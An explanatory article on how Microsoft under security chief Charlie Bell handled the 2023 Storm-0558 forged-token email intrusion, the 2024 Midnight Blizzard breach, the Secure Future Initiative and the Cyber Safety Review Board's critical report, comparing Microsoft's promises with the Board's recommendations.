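# Charlie Bell and Microsoft's response to the Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard breaches

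## The Storm-0558 email intrusion of 2023 and Bell's first response

Charlie Bell is a software engineer and executive who ran Microsoft's security organisation from 2021 until February 2026. Before that he spent 23 years at Amazon, which had bought his start-up in 1998, and from 2006 he led the services side of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). CRN's *AWS Veteran Charlie Bell Takes Microsoft Cybersecurity Role* describes him as a prime candidate for the top job at AWS. Instead he took a new post at Microsoft covering security, compliance, identity and management, and reported directly to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Bloomberg's *Former Amazon Cloud Executive Joins Microsoft to Lead Security* (2021). Bell later told investors, in the talk transcribed as Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (2024), that he moved because a large part of the security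 problem lay above the infrastructure that AWS sold, in areas such as identity, and Microsoft already handled a good deal of identity for AWS's own customers. Identity systems establish who is making a request to a computer system, and Microsoft's failed in 2023.

Two state-linked hacking groups broke into Microsoft's systems during Bell's tenure. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name at the time for a China-linked espionage group, read the email of senior US officials in 2023. Midnight Blizzard, which the US government ties to Russian intelligence, broke into Microsoft's own corporate email, and the company disclosed the intrusion in January 2024. Microsoft had launched a security reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Five months later, in April 2024, a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate.

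### Tokens and signing keys

Users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations, sign in once through a separate identity system. That system issues an access token, a digital pass that identifies the user and specifies what they may open. It signs each token with a private signing key, which nobody else should hold. The email service has only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and it opens the mailbox if the signature is valid.

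Microsoft (2023) explained this arrangement and its weak point in a technical analysis of the intrusion published on 14 July. Anyone who obtains the private key can forge tokens in other people's names, and the services will accept them. Passwords and second login factors don't prevent this, because the identity system checks them before it issues a token, and a forger skips that stage.

*Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, compares signing keys with the keys that protect web traffic. A thief with an identity provider's signing key can go straight to any mailbox or file store that trusts it, while one with Google's web key would first have to impersonate a Google server to gain much. The thief with the signing key also forges tokens on their own computer, so the provider has no record of issuing them.

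Providers limit the damage from a stolen signing key through key rotation, replacing keys at regular intervals so that a stolen one soon stops working. They also try to limit what any one key can access. A shared cloud is divided into tenants, one for each customer organisation, with its own users and settings. Microsoft also separated organisations' accounts from consumers' personal accounts. Each side had its own identity system and keys, so a consumer key should not have given access to a government department's tenant.

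### How a key from 2016 opened government mailboxes

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most complete account of what went wrong. The Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts under the Department of Homeland Security, took evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than twenty years ago, and staff rotated its signing keys by hand. The company later automated rotation in its newer enterprise system and intended to do the same for the consumer system, but had not done so by 2023. It had planned to retire a consumer key from 2016 in March 2021, but delayed this because of unforeseen trouble in hardening the consumer key systems. That same year, Microsoft had a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation and stopped rotating consumer keys altogether.

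Microsoft did not replace the manual work with an automated system to alert the responsible teams to old consumer keys that were still active, so the 2016 key stayed valid. Wiz traced the key through archived copies of Microsoft's published lists of keys that applications should trust. The key was still listed in late June 2023, though its certificate had expired on 4 April 2021.

An old consumer key should have exposed only consumer mail. But customers had asked for a common address where their software could look up the current keys of both the consumer and enterprise identity systems, and Microsoft provided it without adequately updating the code libraries that it and its partners used to check tokens. Those libraries did not distinguish consumer keys from enterprise ones, so Exchange Online accepted a token for an official's work account even though it was signed with a consumer key.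 With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

Microsoft's analysis found another design flaw in the part of its web mail software that issues tokens. Once inside, the intruders could present a token they had already obtained from it and receive a new one.

Ordinary measures would have broken this chain of events. According to the Board, the key would have stopped working by 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished its automated system or set up alerts for ageing keys. Without the validation flaw, the attackers could not have reached the State and Commerce Departments. Bell did not create the problem, since the key's missed retirement date fell about six months before Microsoft announced his appointment. But he was in charge of an organisation with "identity" in its title for most of the two years in which nobody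 fixed it.

Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses for how Storm-0558 got the key, ranging from an insider who copied it at its creation to an adversary who broke the cryptography with a quantum computer, and assigned teams to each. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key had been stolen. The explanation that Microsoft (2023) published in September was by then only a "leading hypothesis". The company could repair the faults that had made the key so useful, but it could not prove that it had closed the route by which the key was stolen.

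### The victims, and the alert that caught the intruders

The first access Microsoft identified was on 15 May 2023. The intrusion may have started earlier, since the Board heard that this date reflected standard 30-day log retention. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. It took about 60,000 emails, all unclassified, from the State Department alone, as a department spokesman confirmed in AFP's *US State Department says 60,000 emails taken in alleged Chinese hack* (2023).

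Many of the American officials on the list dealt with China, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to travel to Beijing. The intruders broke into only 22 organisations, although their key could open almost everything. Microsoft attributed this to restraint, saying they seemed to weigh what they wanted to read against the risk of discovery.

The State Department discovered the intrusion. Its security team had used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to the contents of mailboxes, to learn which applications normally touched which mailboxes. The team had also built a custom alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag departures from that pattern. On 15 June 2023 analysts noticed an anomaly, and the next day the alert fired several times. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft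 that day. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, later honoured Gharun Lacy, who led the response. The head of the department's Diplomatic Security Service at the time told the programme that without the work of Lacy's team, the intrusion could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Microsoft's investigators at first wrongly assumed that the intruders had stolen genuine tokens, probably with malware on State Department devices. They recognised only on 26 June that someone was forging tokens with a Microsoft key, and they worked through the night on it.

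The Board and Microsoft give conflicting dates for the repair, and the Board does not resolve the conflict. In its timeline, the Board says Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, two days before the date it gives for Microsoft understanding that the key was involved. It cites an anonymised source and Microsoft's 14 July analysis. But in that analysis, Microsoft says it blocked the forged tokens in web mail on 27 June, replaced the key on 29 June and applied the last block on consumer accounts on 3 July. The archived lists that Wiz examined fit Microsoft's dates better, because the key disappears from them between 27 June and 5 July.

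### A log that cost extra

The State Department could build its alert because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, a premium package for government agencies. Customers on cheaper plans could not see MailItemsAccessed, and few if any of the other victims had paid for access to it.

This left them unable to investigate earlier activity themselves, so they had to rely on Microsoft's account of what they had lost. On 23 June Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim and switched on the enhanced logging, but the new logs only covered activity from then on. Microsoft had not collected the earlier records because Commerce had not held the licence at the time. Commerce then asked for the internal logs on which Microsoft had based its conclusions, and received portions of them. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce data to 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed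 that the first access was on 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

The missing log, MailItemsAccessed, would have held the evidence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) simulated the email theft, though it could not reproduce the forgery without the stolen key, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. But having the log is not enough. The Board heard that few organisations studied such a large record in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

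Bell was in charge of Microsoft's security business, which brought in more than $15 billion a year according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Looks to AI to Fight Hackers* (2022). CISA had spent several years identifying logs that were critical for catching intruders but cost extra on Microsoft's basic enterprise licence. On 19 July 2023, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft agreed to give standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log previously reserved for the premium tier. It also raised the default retention period from 90 days to 180, with the rollout to begin in September.

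The intrusion probably hastened this decision but was not the only cause, since CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that the two sides had been working on it for over a year. Microsoft did not mention Storm-0558 in the announcement and presented the change as a response to growing threats from nation states.

### Bell's post of 11 July 2023

Bell had described the threat in much the same way eight days earlier, when he gave Microsoft's first public account of the intrusion in *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, a post on the company's blog Microsoft On the Issues. He opened with the "exponential rise and frequency of sophisticated attacks" and went on to describe well-resourced adversaries who need only one compromised login to gain lasting access. He had already made this case before the breach, at a conference in 2022, where GeekWire reported that he warned "the threat is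 growing" and recommended many layers of defence.

The talk of compromised logins was a poor description of Storm-0558's method. The intruders forged authentication tokens with a Microsoft signing key, so they did not need anybody's login, and customers could not have kept them out by being more careful with passwords.

Bell disclosed that the attackers had used forged tokens and an "acquired" consumer signing key, that they had had access since 15 May, and that about 25 organisations were affected. He also acknowledged that a customer's report had prompted the investigation. He wrote only briefly about responsibility, saying that the "accountability starts right here at Microsoft" and that the company was continually evaluating itself and hardening its identity systems against "evolving risks around keys and tokens". He did not name any mistake or give a deadline or measure that customers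 could later use to check the promise.

He left out the validation flaw, without which the key could not have opened a single government mailbox. He did not give the key's age or mention that Microsoft had meant to retire it two years before. He said nothing about how the group had obtained it, who the victims were, or the premium log that had exposed the intrusion. Some of this is easy to excuse. Microsoft did not know how the theft had happened, and victims may well have preferred not to see their names in a blog post. (The Board states that Microsoft's first post did name the Commerce Department, without warning it beforehand, but neither of the company's two posts of 11 July does so in its current wording.)

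It is harder to excuse Bell for leaving out the flaw and the key's age, because on the Board's account Microsoft had known about both since 26 June. In a companion post for security specialists, which came out the same day as Bell's and which he linked to, Microsoft (2023) admitted that the group had "exploited a token validation issue". Three days later the company called it an error in its own code. Microsoft therefore disclosed the flaw to technical readers, while Bell, the executive in charge, wrote for everyone else about the rising threat.

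Within a day, on 12 July, CISA and the FBI reported in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (CISA, 2023) that a federal agency had spotted the suspicious activity and told Microsoft about it. Officials identified the agency as the State Department, according to Fortune (2023).

Later findings undercut several of Bell's reassurances. He wrote of "a small number" of related consumer accounts, which the Board put at 503. Microsoft had given the FBI a list of affected US accounts the day before he published, so it had some idea of the total. He wrote that Microsoft had contacted the affected customers, but some of them told the FBI that they had taken the messages for spam, and the bureau eventually notified every account owner it could identify. Congressman Bacon thought his notice looked fraudulent. Bell also praised the cooperation with CISA. The Board found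 that Microsoft had waited to contact the agency until it was surer of its facts, and that CISA contacted Microsoft first. The FBI, however, described Microsoft's help as critically important to its own work.

That summer, Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the attorney general and the heads of CISA and the Federal Trade Commission, asking them to hold Microsoft responsible for what he called its "negligence", according to SiliconANGLE's *What's behind Microsoft's big security shakeup* (2023).

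### How far the key reached

Microsoft had reported forged tokens in two places, Outlook.com and the web version of Exchange Online. On 21 July Wiz published evidence that the stolen key could have been used to forge tokens for many more applications. Its researchers matched the key's thumbprint, which Microsoft had released, to an entry on the public lists of trusted keys, and then worked out which kinds of application relied on those lists. These included every application that accepted personal Microsoft accounts under the newer version of Microsoft's login protocol, such as SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and other companies' products with a "login with Microsoft" button.

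Applications built for a single tenant were safe from forged tokens, as were those on the older protocol. In applications that served both personal and work accounts, a forger could pose as a personal user, but could impersonate a work account only if the developer had omitted an extra check on who had issued the token. Wiz suspected that many developers had omitted it. The check was Microsoft's own addition to the standard, and each developer had to build it in. Microsoft added it to its official developer kit only on 12 July, the day after Bell's post.

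Microsoft told CRN that Wiz had described "hypothetical attack scenarios" that Microsoft had not observed in practice, according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that many of the claims were "speculative and not evidence-based". This criticism seems at odds with the end of Wiz's article, where the researchers thank Microsoft's team for helping them ensure its technical accuracy. Wiz sells cloud security and had something to gain from a larger story, but anyone could repeat its method by looking up the same lists.

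Wiz was largely describing what the key could do, while Microsoft answered with what it had seen the intruders do. The Board agreed with Wiz that Storm-0558 could have used the key against other Microsoft services and outside applications. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group, that the intruders had accessed only Exchange Online. There is good reason to believe this about Microsoft's own services. Its systems no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, so every token with that signature was a forgery and was easy to spot in a search. But outside applications checked tokens themselves, and Wiz found that most of their owners had never kept the logs that would show a forged one.

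## The November 2023 reform plan and the Midnight Blizzard intrusion

Microsoft announced the first version of the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) on 2 November 2023, while the Cyber Safety Review Board was reviewing the email intrusion. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had announced the review on 11 August, and Microsoft began submitting evidence in November.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, presented the programme in Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023). It consisted of AI-based defences, a campaign for international norms against cyberattacks on civilians, and a set of engineering changes for which Bell was responsible. Bell described the engineering changes in an email to staff that he wrote with Scott Guthrie, the head of cloud and AI, and Rajesh Jha, the head of Experiences and Devices. Microsoft (2023) published the email the same day.

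### What Bell's memo promised

Bell and his co-authors wanted to build security checks into every stage of writing and running software, and to use more automation and AI to do it. Microsoft would run CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns linked to security flaws, on all its commercial products. Engineers would write more code in languages such as Rust and C#, which prevent many common memory errors. Smith added that engineers would use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to test code against advanced attacks.

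The memo also promised that Microsoft would apply 99 baseline security controls to its own tenants by default and use software to automatically correct settings that strayed from the baseline. Customers would get stricter defaults too, especially for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

The identity commitments most directly addressed the causes of the Storm-0558 intrusion. Microsoft would move its signing keys into hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without letting anyone copy it out. It would also automate the rotation of consumer and enterprise keys and remove all human access to them. Every Microsoft product would have to use standard code libraries for identity. The Board later found that the variety of libraries had made it harder to check tokens correctly and had slowed the repair. But a shared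 library helps only if it contains the right check, and the code behind the 2023 flaw had also been shared.

Finally, Microsoft planned to halve the time it took to fix flaws in its cloud. Bell had already met resistance over speed. *Microsoft's Forgoes Its Secure Future*, a later retrospective in the security newsletter Seriously Risky Business, cites a 2022 profile in The Information, which reported that long-serving managers resisted his proposals for responding faster to vulnerabilities because they thought his standards were too high. The newsletter, a persistent critic of the company, calls the November programme "lacklustre".

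The memo's only numerical target for a security result was to halve the repair time, and Bell gave neither the current figure nor a deadline. The other numbers concerned coverage. Microsoft published the first in a series of progress updates, *Enhancing protection*, in March 2024. By then it was using CodeQL to scan 86 per cent of its commercial businesses' code repositories in Azure DevOps, its software development platform, according to Petri's *How Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative Leverages AI to Transform Software Development*. Bret Arsenault, the company's chief cybersecurity adviser, expected the remaining 14 per cent to take several years. These figures showed customers how much code Microsoft scanned, but not how many flaws it found or how quickly engineers fixed them.

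### How Microsoft justified the plan

Smith justified the programme by pointing to the "increasing speed, scale, and sophistication of cyberattacks". He cited state hackers inside American critical infrastructure, a rise of more than 200 per cent in ransomware attempts since September 2022, and a tenfold rise in identity-based threats such as password attacks. He mentioned Microsoft's own breach only briefly, writing that similar activity over the summer had targeted cloud infrastructure, "including at Microsoft", and Bell's memo did not mention the breach.

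Part of the new key system was maintenance that Microsoft had put off before the breach. SecurityWeek described the announcement as a response to "a spate of embarrassing hacks".

Bell continued to present the programme as a response to the threat from attackers. In ArcaMax's *Microsoft, beset by hacks, grapples with problem years in the making*, he described the attackers as "incredibly good at collecting data over time" and said the onslaught had made executives "step back for a moment". He expanded the programme the following May in Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024), where he again wrote that Microsoft had launched it to prepare for the growing scale of attacks. This doesn't explain why a key due for retirement in 2021 still worked in 2023, though the attackers may well have been improving.

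### From a test account to executives' mail

Later that November a second state group, Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft. The US and British governments identify it as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group mainly spies on governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT suppliers in the United States and Europe.

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the intrusion on 19 January. The attack had begun in late November and gone undetected for at least six weeks, until the company's security team detected it on 12 January. The group had taken emails and attachments from members of the senior leadership team and from staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors filed the same day, Microsoft added that it had removed the intruders from the email accounts on or about 13 January.

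Microsoft explained the method on 25 January in *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The group began with password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts, because many guesses at one account will soon lock it. Midnight Blizzard was more cautious, picking a limited number of accounts, making few attempts, and sending them through home internet addresses that ordinary people were also using. One guess opened an account in an old test tenant. The account did not have multifactor authentication, so the password was enough.

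The group used a test account, which should have given it nothing of value, to find and take over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.

Cloud applications can hold their own permissions, as employees do. A video-conferencing tool, for example, may need to read calendars and mailboxes. Administrators can grant that access through OAuth, an open standard for giving applications access to data, and the tool can then work without a person signing in each time. An application is over-permissioned if it has more access than it needs. Anyone who takes over an application gains its access, and a disused application is especially risky because people may have stopped watching it.

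Midnight Blizzard created more applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. It then used the old test application to give the new applications an Exchange Online role called "full_access_as_app", which allows access to mailboxes, and collected mail through them. Hackers who control applications like these can keep their access even after losing the account they started with, so resetting the guessed password might not have removed the group. The group first looked for what Microsoft knew about it.

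This time Microsoft found the intruders without a customer's help, by examining records of how applications had used its email service. It noted that it had given more customers the same kind of audit logging the year before.

Microsoft stated in January that the attack was "not the result of a vulnerability in Microsoft products or services". This was true in the narrow sense that the software did what its settings allowed, but Microsoft had chosen those settings. Microsoft wrote in its guidance that its current policies would have required multifactor authentication if the same team had set up the tenant that day. It evidently had a suitable rule for new systems but had not enforced it on this old one. It did not explain why a test application had so much access to corporate mail. Its first advice to customers was to audit the privileges of all their accounts and applications, especially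 unknown or disused ones.

### What Microsoft disclosed in March

Microsoft said in its January post that "a very small percentage" of corporate email accounts were affected, without giving a number. At that point, it had found no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

On 8 March Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard had accessed some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The group was using information from the stolen emails, some of which contained passwords, keys and other credentials. Some parts of the attack, including password spraying, had grown as much as tenfold between January and February. In an amended notice to investors, Microsoft (2024) described the attack as ongoing and warned that "further unauthorized access may occur". It still reported no material effect on its operations.

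The January statement may have been true when Microsoft published it. In March, Microsoft said it had seen the new evidence "in recent weeks", and the group may have reached the source code only after the January statement. But cutting off the intruders' access to the mailboxes in January had not ended the danger, because they already had copies of the emails and could try any credentials in them that still worked.

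Some of those credentials belonged to customers, who had emailed them to Microsoft. The company contacted these customers as it found their secrets in the stolen mail. It also reported no evidence that customer-facing systems hosted by Microsoft had been compromised. This assurance was narrower than the one in January, which had covered "customer environments" in general, and it did not rule out that the intruders had used a customer's password on a system hosted elsewhere.

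CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies, described the danger to customers more directly. CISA wrote that Midnight Blizzard was using the stolen authentication details "to gain, or attempt to gain" further access to Microsoft customers' systems. The group had also taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft, which CISA judged a "grave and unacceptable risk".

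CISA usually issues emergency directives to make agencies patch particular flaws or stop activity that attackers are exploiting, according to The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog*. This one also required agencies to review their correspondence with Microsoft. They had to replace any exposed passwords, keys or tokens immediately. By 30 April they had to check the affected accounts for signs of misuse, work out what their stolen emails contained and assess the consequences. Their first progress reports were due on 8 April, three days before CISA (2024) made the directive public. The agency warned then that the theft might also have affected other organisations, which were not bound by the directive.

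Like the victims of Storm-0558, agencies depended on Microsoft to learn what they had lost. The company agreed to give them identifying details of the stolen emails that contained credentials, and to supply such details for the rest of the federal correspondence if a joint government task force asked. CISA did not state in the directive how many agencies were affected. It closed the directive in January 2026 after determining that its objectives had been achieved, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*.

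### The two breaches compared

Storm-0558 forged authentication tokens, whereas Midnight Blizzard signed in to a real account with its password, and a second login factor might well have stopped it. It then used permissions that Microsoft had granted earlier and never withdrawn. Microsoft could describe this route in detail within two weeks of detecting the intrusion, but it still could not explain how Storm-0558 had stolen the key it used.

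In both cases, Microsoft had separated a less sensitive area from a more sensitive one but left an old link between them. Attackers could use the old consumer key to open government mailboxes and a neglected test application to open those of Microsoft's executives.

The November plan addressed the main Storm-0558 faults. Automated rotation would have retired the old key, hardware storage would have made a key harder to steal, and properly maintained standard libraries should have rejected the forged tokens. The plan did less about the lack of logs that, the Board found, kept Microsoft from establishing how or when the key had been stolen. Bell's memo promised extra identity logging for applications but did not mention logging access to the keys themselves.

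The plan covered the weaknesses behind Midnight Blizzard less well. The 99 baseline controls for internal tenants would presumably have required multifactor authentication on the test account. Microsoft had announced them only about three weeks before the break-in, which was too little time to apply them to every old tenant, so the intrusion does not show that the controls failed. But Bell had set no deadline for applying them and had not mentioned a search for forgotten tenants. He promised consistent management of access rights for users, devices and services, which might eventually have identified the test application, but he made no specific commitment to find applications with excessive permissions. He also did not address the credentials that customers and staff were sending by email.

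Bell had written in his memo that no enterprise had "the luxury of jettisoning legacy infrastructure". In January, however, Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its own old systems immediately, even if this disrupted the business. It presented this as a continuation of the November plan, in which it said it had already announced a shift in the balance between security and business risk. Microsoft had not mentioned such a shift in either of its 2 November posts. Smith had stressed that the company was "keenly sensitive" to the effect of stricter login defaults on older systems, and Bell had told staff that the changes would support the company's business goals.

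## The Cyber Safety Review Board's report and Bell's reply in May 2024

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 to draw lessons from major incidents, according to the board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024). The board's third study covered the Exchange Online intrusion. Eight of the twelve members who took part were federal officials, including representatives of the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the other four came from outside government.

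The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on voluntary evidence. The 20 organisations it interviewed included victims, the British and Canadian cyber agencies, Wiz, and Microsoft's cloud rivals Amazon, Google and Oracle. The Board's chair and deputy chair wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully and that they believed it had answered every question as well as it could. The report is dated 20 March 2024, and the department published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

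At a June 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it was probably a mistake to have competitors' employees on the Board (transcript published as *A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025). Representative Seth Magaziner answered that those members had taken no part in the findings, the report or the recommendations. None of the twelve participants in the review worked for a major cloud provider. But Microsoft's rivals did describe their own security to the Board, and Smith did not believe that Microsoft had seen what they said.

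### The verdict

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It gave seven grounds. Microsoft had made a cascade of avoidable errors, had not noticed the theft of its own key, and lacked controls that other providers had. In 2021 it had let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network. It had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. Midnight Blizzard had then broken in too. The last ground was that Microsoft had to meet the highest standards of security and openness because so many essential services depended on its products.

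The Board did not investigate Midnight Blizzard, which was outside the scope of its review. But it cited the breach, based on what Microsoft had disclosed, as a sign that the company still lacked the necessary governance.

The Board accepted that any one of these failings might be understandable, but argued that together they pointed to a fault in the company's culture. The best evidence for this is the decision to stop rotating consumer keys, which put reliability ahead of security. The Board compared this with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all staff to choose security over new features, and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

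### The crash-dump explanation

The inaccurate explanation came from the 2021 break-in. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G company, in April 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login. Between April and August 2021, the group captured a token, used it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer, and searched for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspected that this intrusion was linked to the stolen key because it knew of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network, but it had no direct evidence of the link.

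Microsoft gave a detailed explanation in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published on 6 September. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed process that engineers use to find the fault. The snapshot should have left out the signing key, but the key stayed in because of a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events inside a program. Staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network, which the engineer's account could reach.

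Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called its explanation "the most probable mechanism". But it wrote that its investigation "has concluded" and marked three faults in the chain as corrected. Some readers considered the matter settled. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported that the key had been "accidentally lurking" in the debugging area.

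Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. In November 2023 it told the Board that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate but had not decided when to correct it. When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose "attorney-client privileged information". On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future", and it published one a week later.

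In the correction of 12 March, Microsoft acknowledged that it had found no such crash dump. It also changed its explanation of the race condition, which had affected whether the snapshot could leave the secure area, not whether the snapshot contained the key. One of the three repairs had therefore fixed a different problem from the one Microsoft had described to customers. Microsoft had called moving snapshots out of the secure area standard practice, but now wrote only that its rules had not prohibited it. Its leading hypothesis still involved "operational errors" and the engineer's account, and it left the original text unchanged below the correction.

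Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". Smith made a similar argument at the hearing, saying his staff had told him that the correction would not have given anyone information they could act on. Customers had no new setting to change, but the Board was concerned with a different decision, how far to trust Microsoft's cloud. Customers who believed the September post thought Microsoft had closed the thief's route, when Microsoft still could not be sure that it had. They needed the correction to judge their own risk, so the Board had the better argument. Smith conceded that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few".

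The post came from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities and attacks. Smith told the committee that, as he recalled, the centre reported up to Bell.

### What other cloud providers did differently

Investigators linked Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys behind RSA's SecurID login codes. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other major cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems in response to such attacks, but that Microsoft had not done enough.

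Google came to rely as much as possible on "stateful" tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them. It can then reject a token that has a valid signature but no record. Google also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the life of tokens it can't check against the database.

Amazon Web Services, Bell's former employer, avoided tokens like those Storm-0558 forged, which work for whoever holds them. It gives each user or role separate credentials and derives narrowly scoped signing keys from them. Each signature authorises one action, so a thief who copies a signed request can only repeat it. Oracle gives every customer's tenant its own key pair, so a thief with one of those keys could not have moved from consumer mail to the State Department's.

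The Board drew on these designs for a list of good practices and noted that each was already in use by at least one major provider. It did not find that any provider used them all, and it knew the rivals' systems only from the rivals' own descriptions. It also recognised that a provider can't check tokens against its own records when an outside company's service accepts them, and that hardware security modules may not cope with the largest systems. The comparison still shows that Microsoft could have built better protection with the technology of the time.

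### What the Board asked of Microsoft

Four of the Board's 25 recommendations appeared under the heading of Microsoft's security culture. The Board asked the chief executive and directors to publish a plan "with specific timelines" for reform across all products, and to hold leaders at every level accountable for it. It suggested they consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It also wanted Microsoft and other providers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to stop charging extra for security logs.

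A further twelve recommendations applied to cloud providers in general. They covered identity systems, logs, openness about incidents and the notification of victims.

### Bell's post of 3 May 2024

Bell replied a month later in *Security above all else*, on Microsoft's security blog. Under his three principles, designers would put security first in any product, protections would be on by default and mandatory, and the company would keep improving its controls and monitoring. He divided the work into six areas: identities and secrets, tenants and production systems, networks, engineering systems, threat detection, and the response to vulnerabilities.

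He also put the chief information security officer in charge of a new governance system, with deputies working alongside the engineering teams. They would report to the senior leadership team every week and to the directors every quarter. Part of the senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones.

Bell reported that Microsoft now automatically enforced multifactor authentication across more than a million of its own tenants, including those for testing, and had removed 730,000 applications that were out of date or below its standards. These steps addressed the weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard had used. He did not give the total number of applications, so readers could not tell how much of the problem remained.

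Bell wrote that his goals "directly align" with all four of the Board's recommendations to Microsoft and all twelve to cloud providers. The table lists six of the main failures, with what the Board wanted and what Bell promised for each.

| Failure | The Board's recommendation | Bell's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Key rotation:** Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 | Replace keys automatically and often, for example every month | "Rapid and automatic rotation", with no interval given |
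| **Token validation:** Exchange Online accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | Check tokens against a record of those issued, and use common code libraries | Stateful checks for 100% of identity tokens and standard libraries in 100% of applications |
| **Key scope:** one key could open almost any mailbox | Tie keys to individual customers | "More fine-grained partitioning" of keys, with no limit given |
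| **Key storage:** Microsoft did not protect the consumer key well enough | Keep keys in isolated systems, with hardware modules where feasible | Hardware storage and protection for signing keys |
| **Logging:** Microsoft could not trace the theft, and most victims lacked the log that exposed the intruders | Log all access to keys, keep those logs for two years after a key expires, and give customers six months of access logs free | Keep all security logs for at least two years and give customers six months of "appropriate" logs |
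| **Public corrections:** Microsoft took six months to correct its September post | Promptly correct significant errors | Improve the "accuracy, effectiveness, transparency, and velocity" of public messaging |

The goals for identity systems closely follow the Board's report. They include stateful checks, which Bell had not promised in November and which would have exposed the forged tokens.

The Board wanted logs to cover a key's whole working life and two years beyond it, but Bell promised only to keep any log for at least two years. If Storm-0558 took the key in April 2021, a two-year rule could have let Microsoft delete the evidence before the State Department reported the intrusion in June 2023. Frequent rotation would make the difference smaller, since no key would stay in use for long. Bell did not write that customers would get their logs free, but Smith told the committee that all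 enterprise customers would have six months of logs at no extra cost. Smith wished Microsoft "had moved faster" on this.

Bell's claim to match all twelve of the general recommendations does not hold up. He listed the subjects that his goals covered and left out one of the Board's headings, victim notification, which accounts for three of the twelve. The Board wanted an unmistakable phone alert for serious cases, checks that high-risk victims had received their warnings, and better ways to connect victims with government help. Bell offered only a general goal to improve "customer engagement", although some victims of Storm-0558 had ignored Microsoft's warnings as spam. (Smith supported the phone alert in June, but said it would need help from Congress, CISA and phone makers.)

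The Board wanted suspected state attacks reported to the US government even where no law required it, but Bell set no goal for this. The Board also asked providers to disclose all vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, even when customers had nothing to repair. Bell promised more technical detail about high-severity cloud vulnerabilities that Microsoft had already published there.

### Targets without dates

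The clearest mismatch between the report and Bell's reply concerns the board's first recommendation specifically for Microsoft. Bell listed 28 goals, 18 of which include the figure "100%", but he gave no completion date for any of them. Customers could see what Microsoft intended to cover but could not tell whether it was behind schedule. The goals for public messaging and for repairing vulnerabilities also lacked a percentage.

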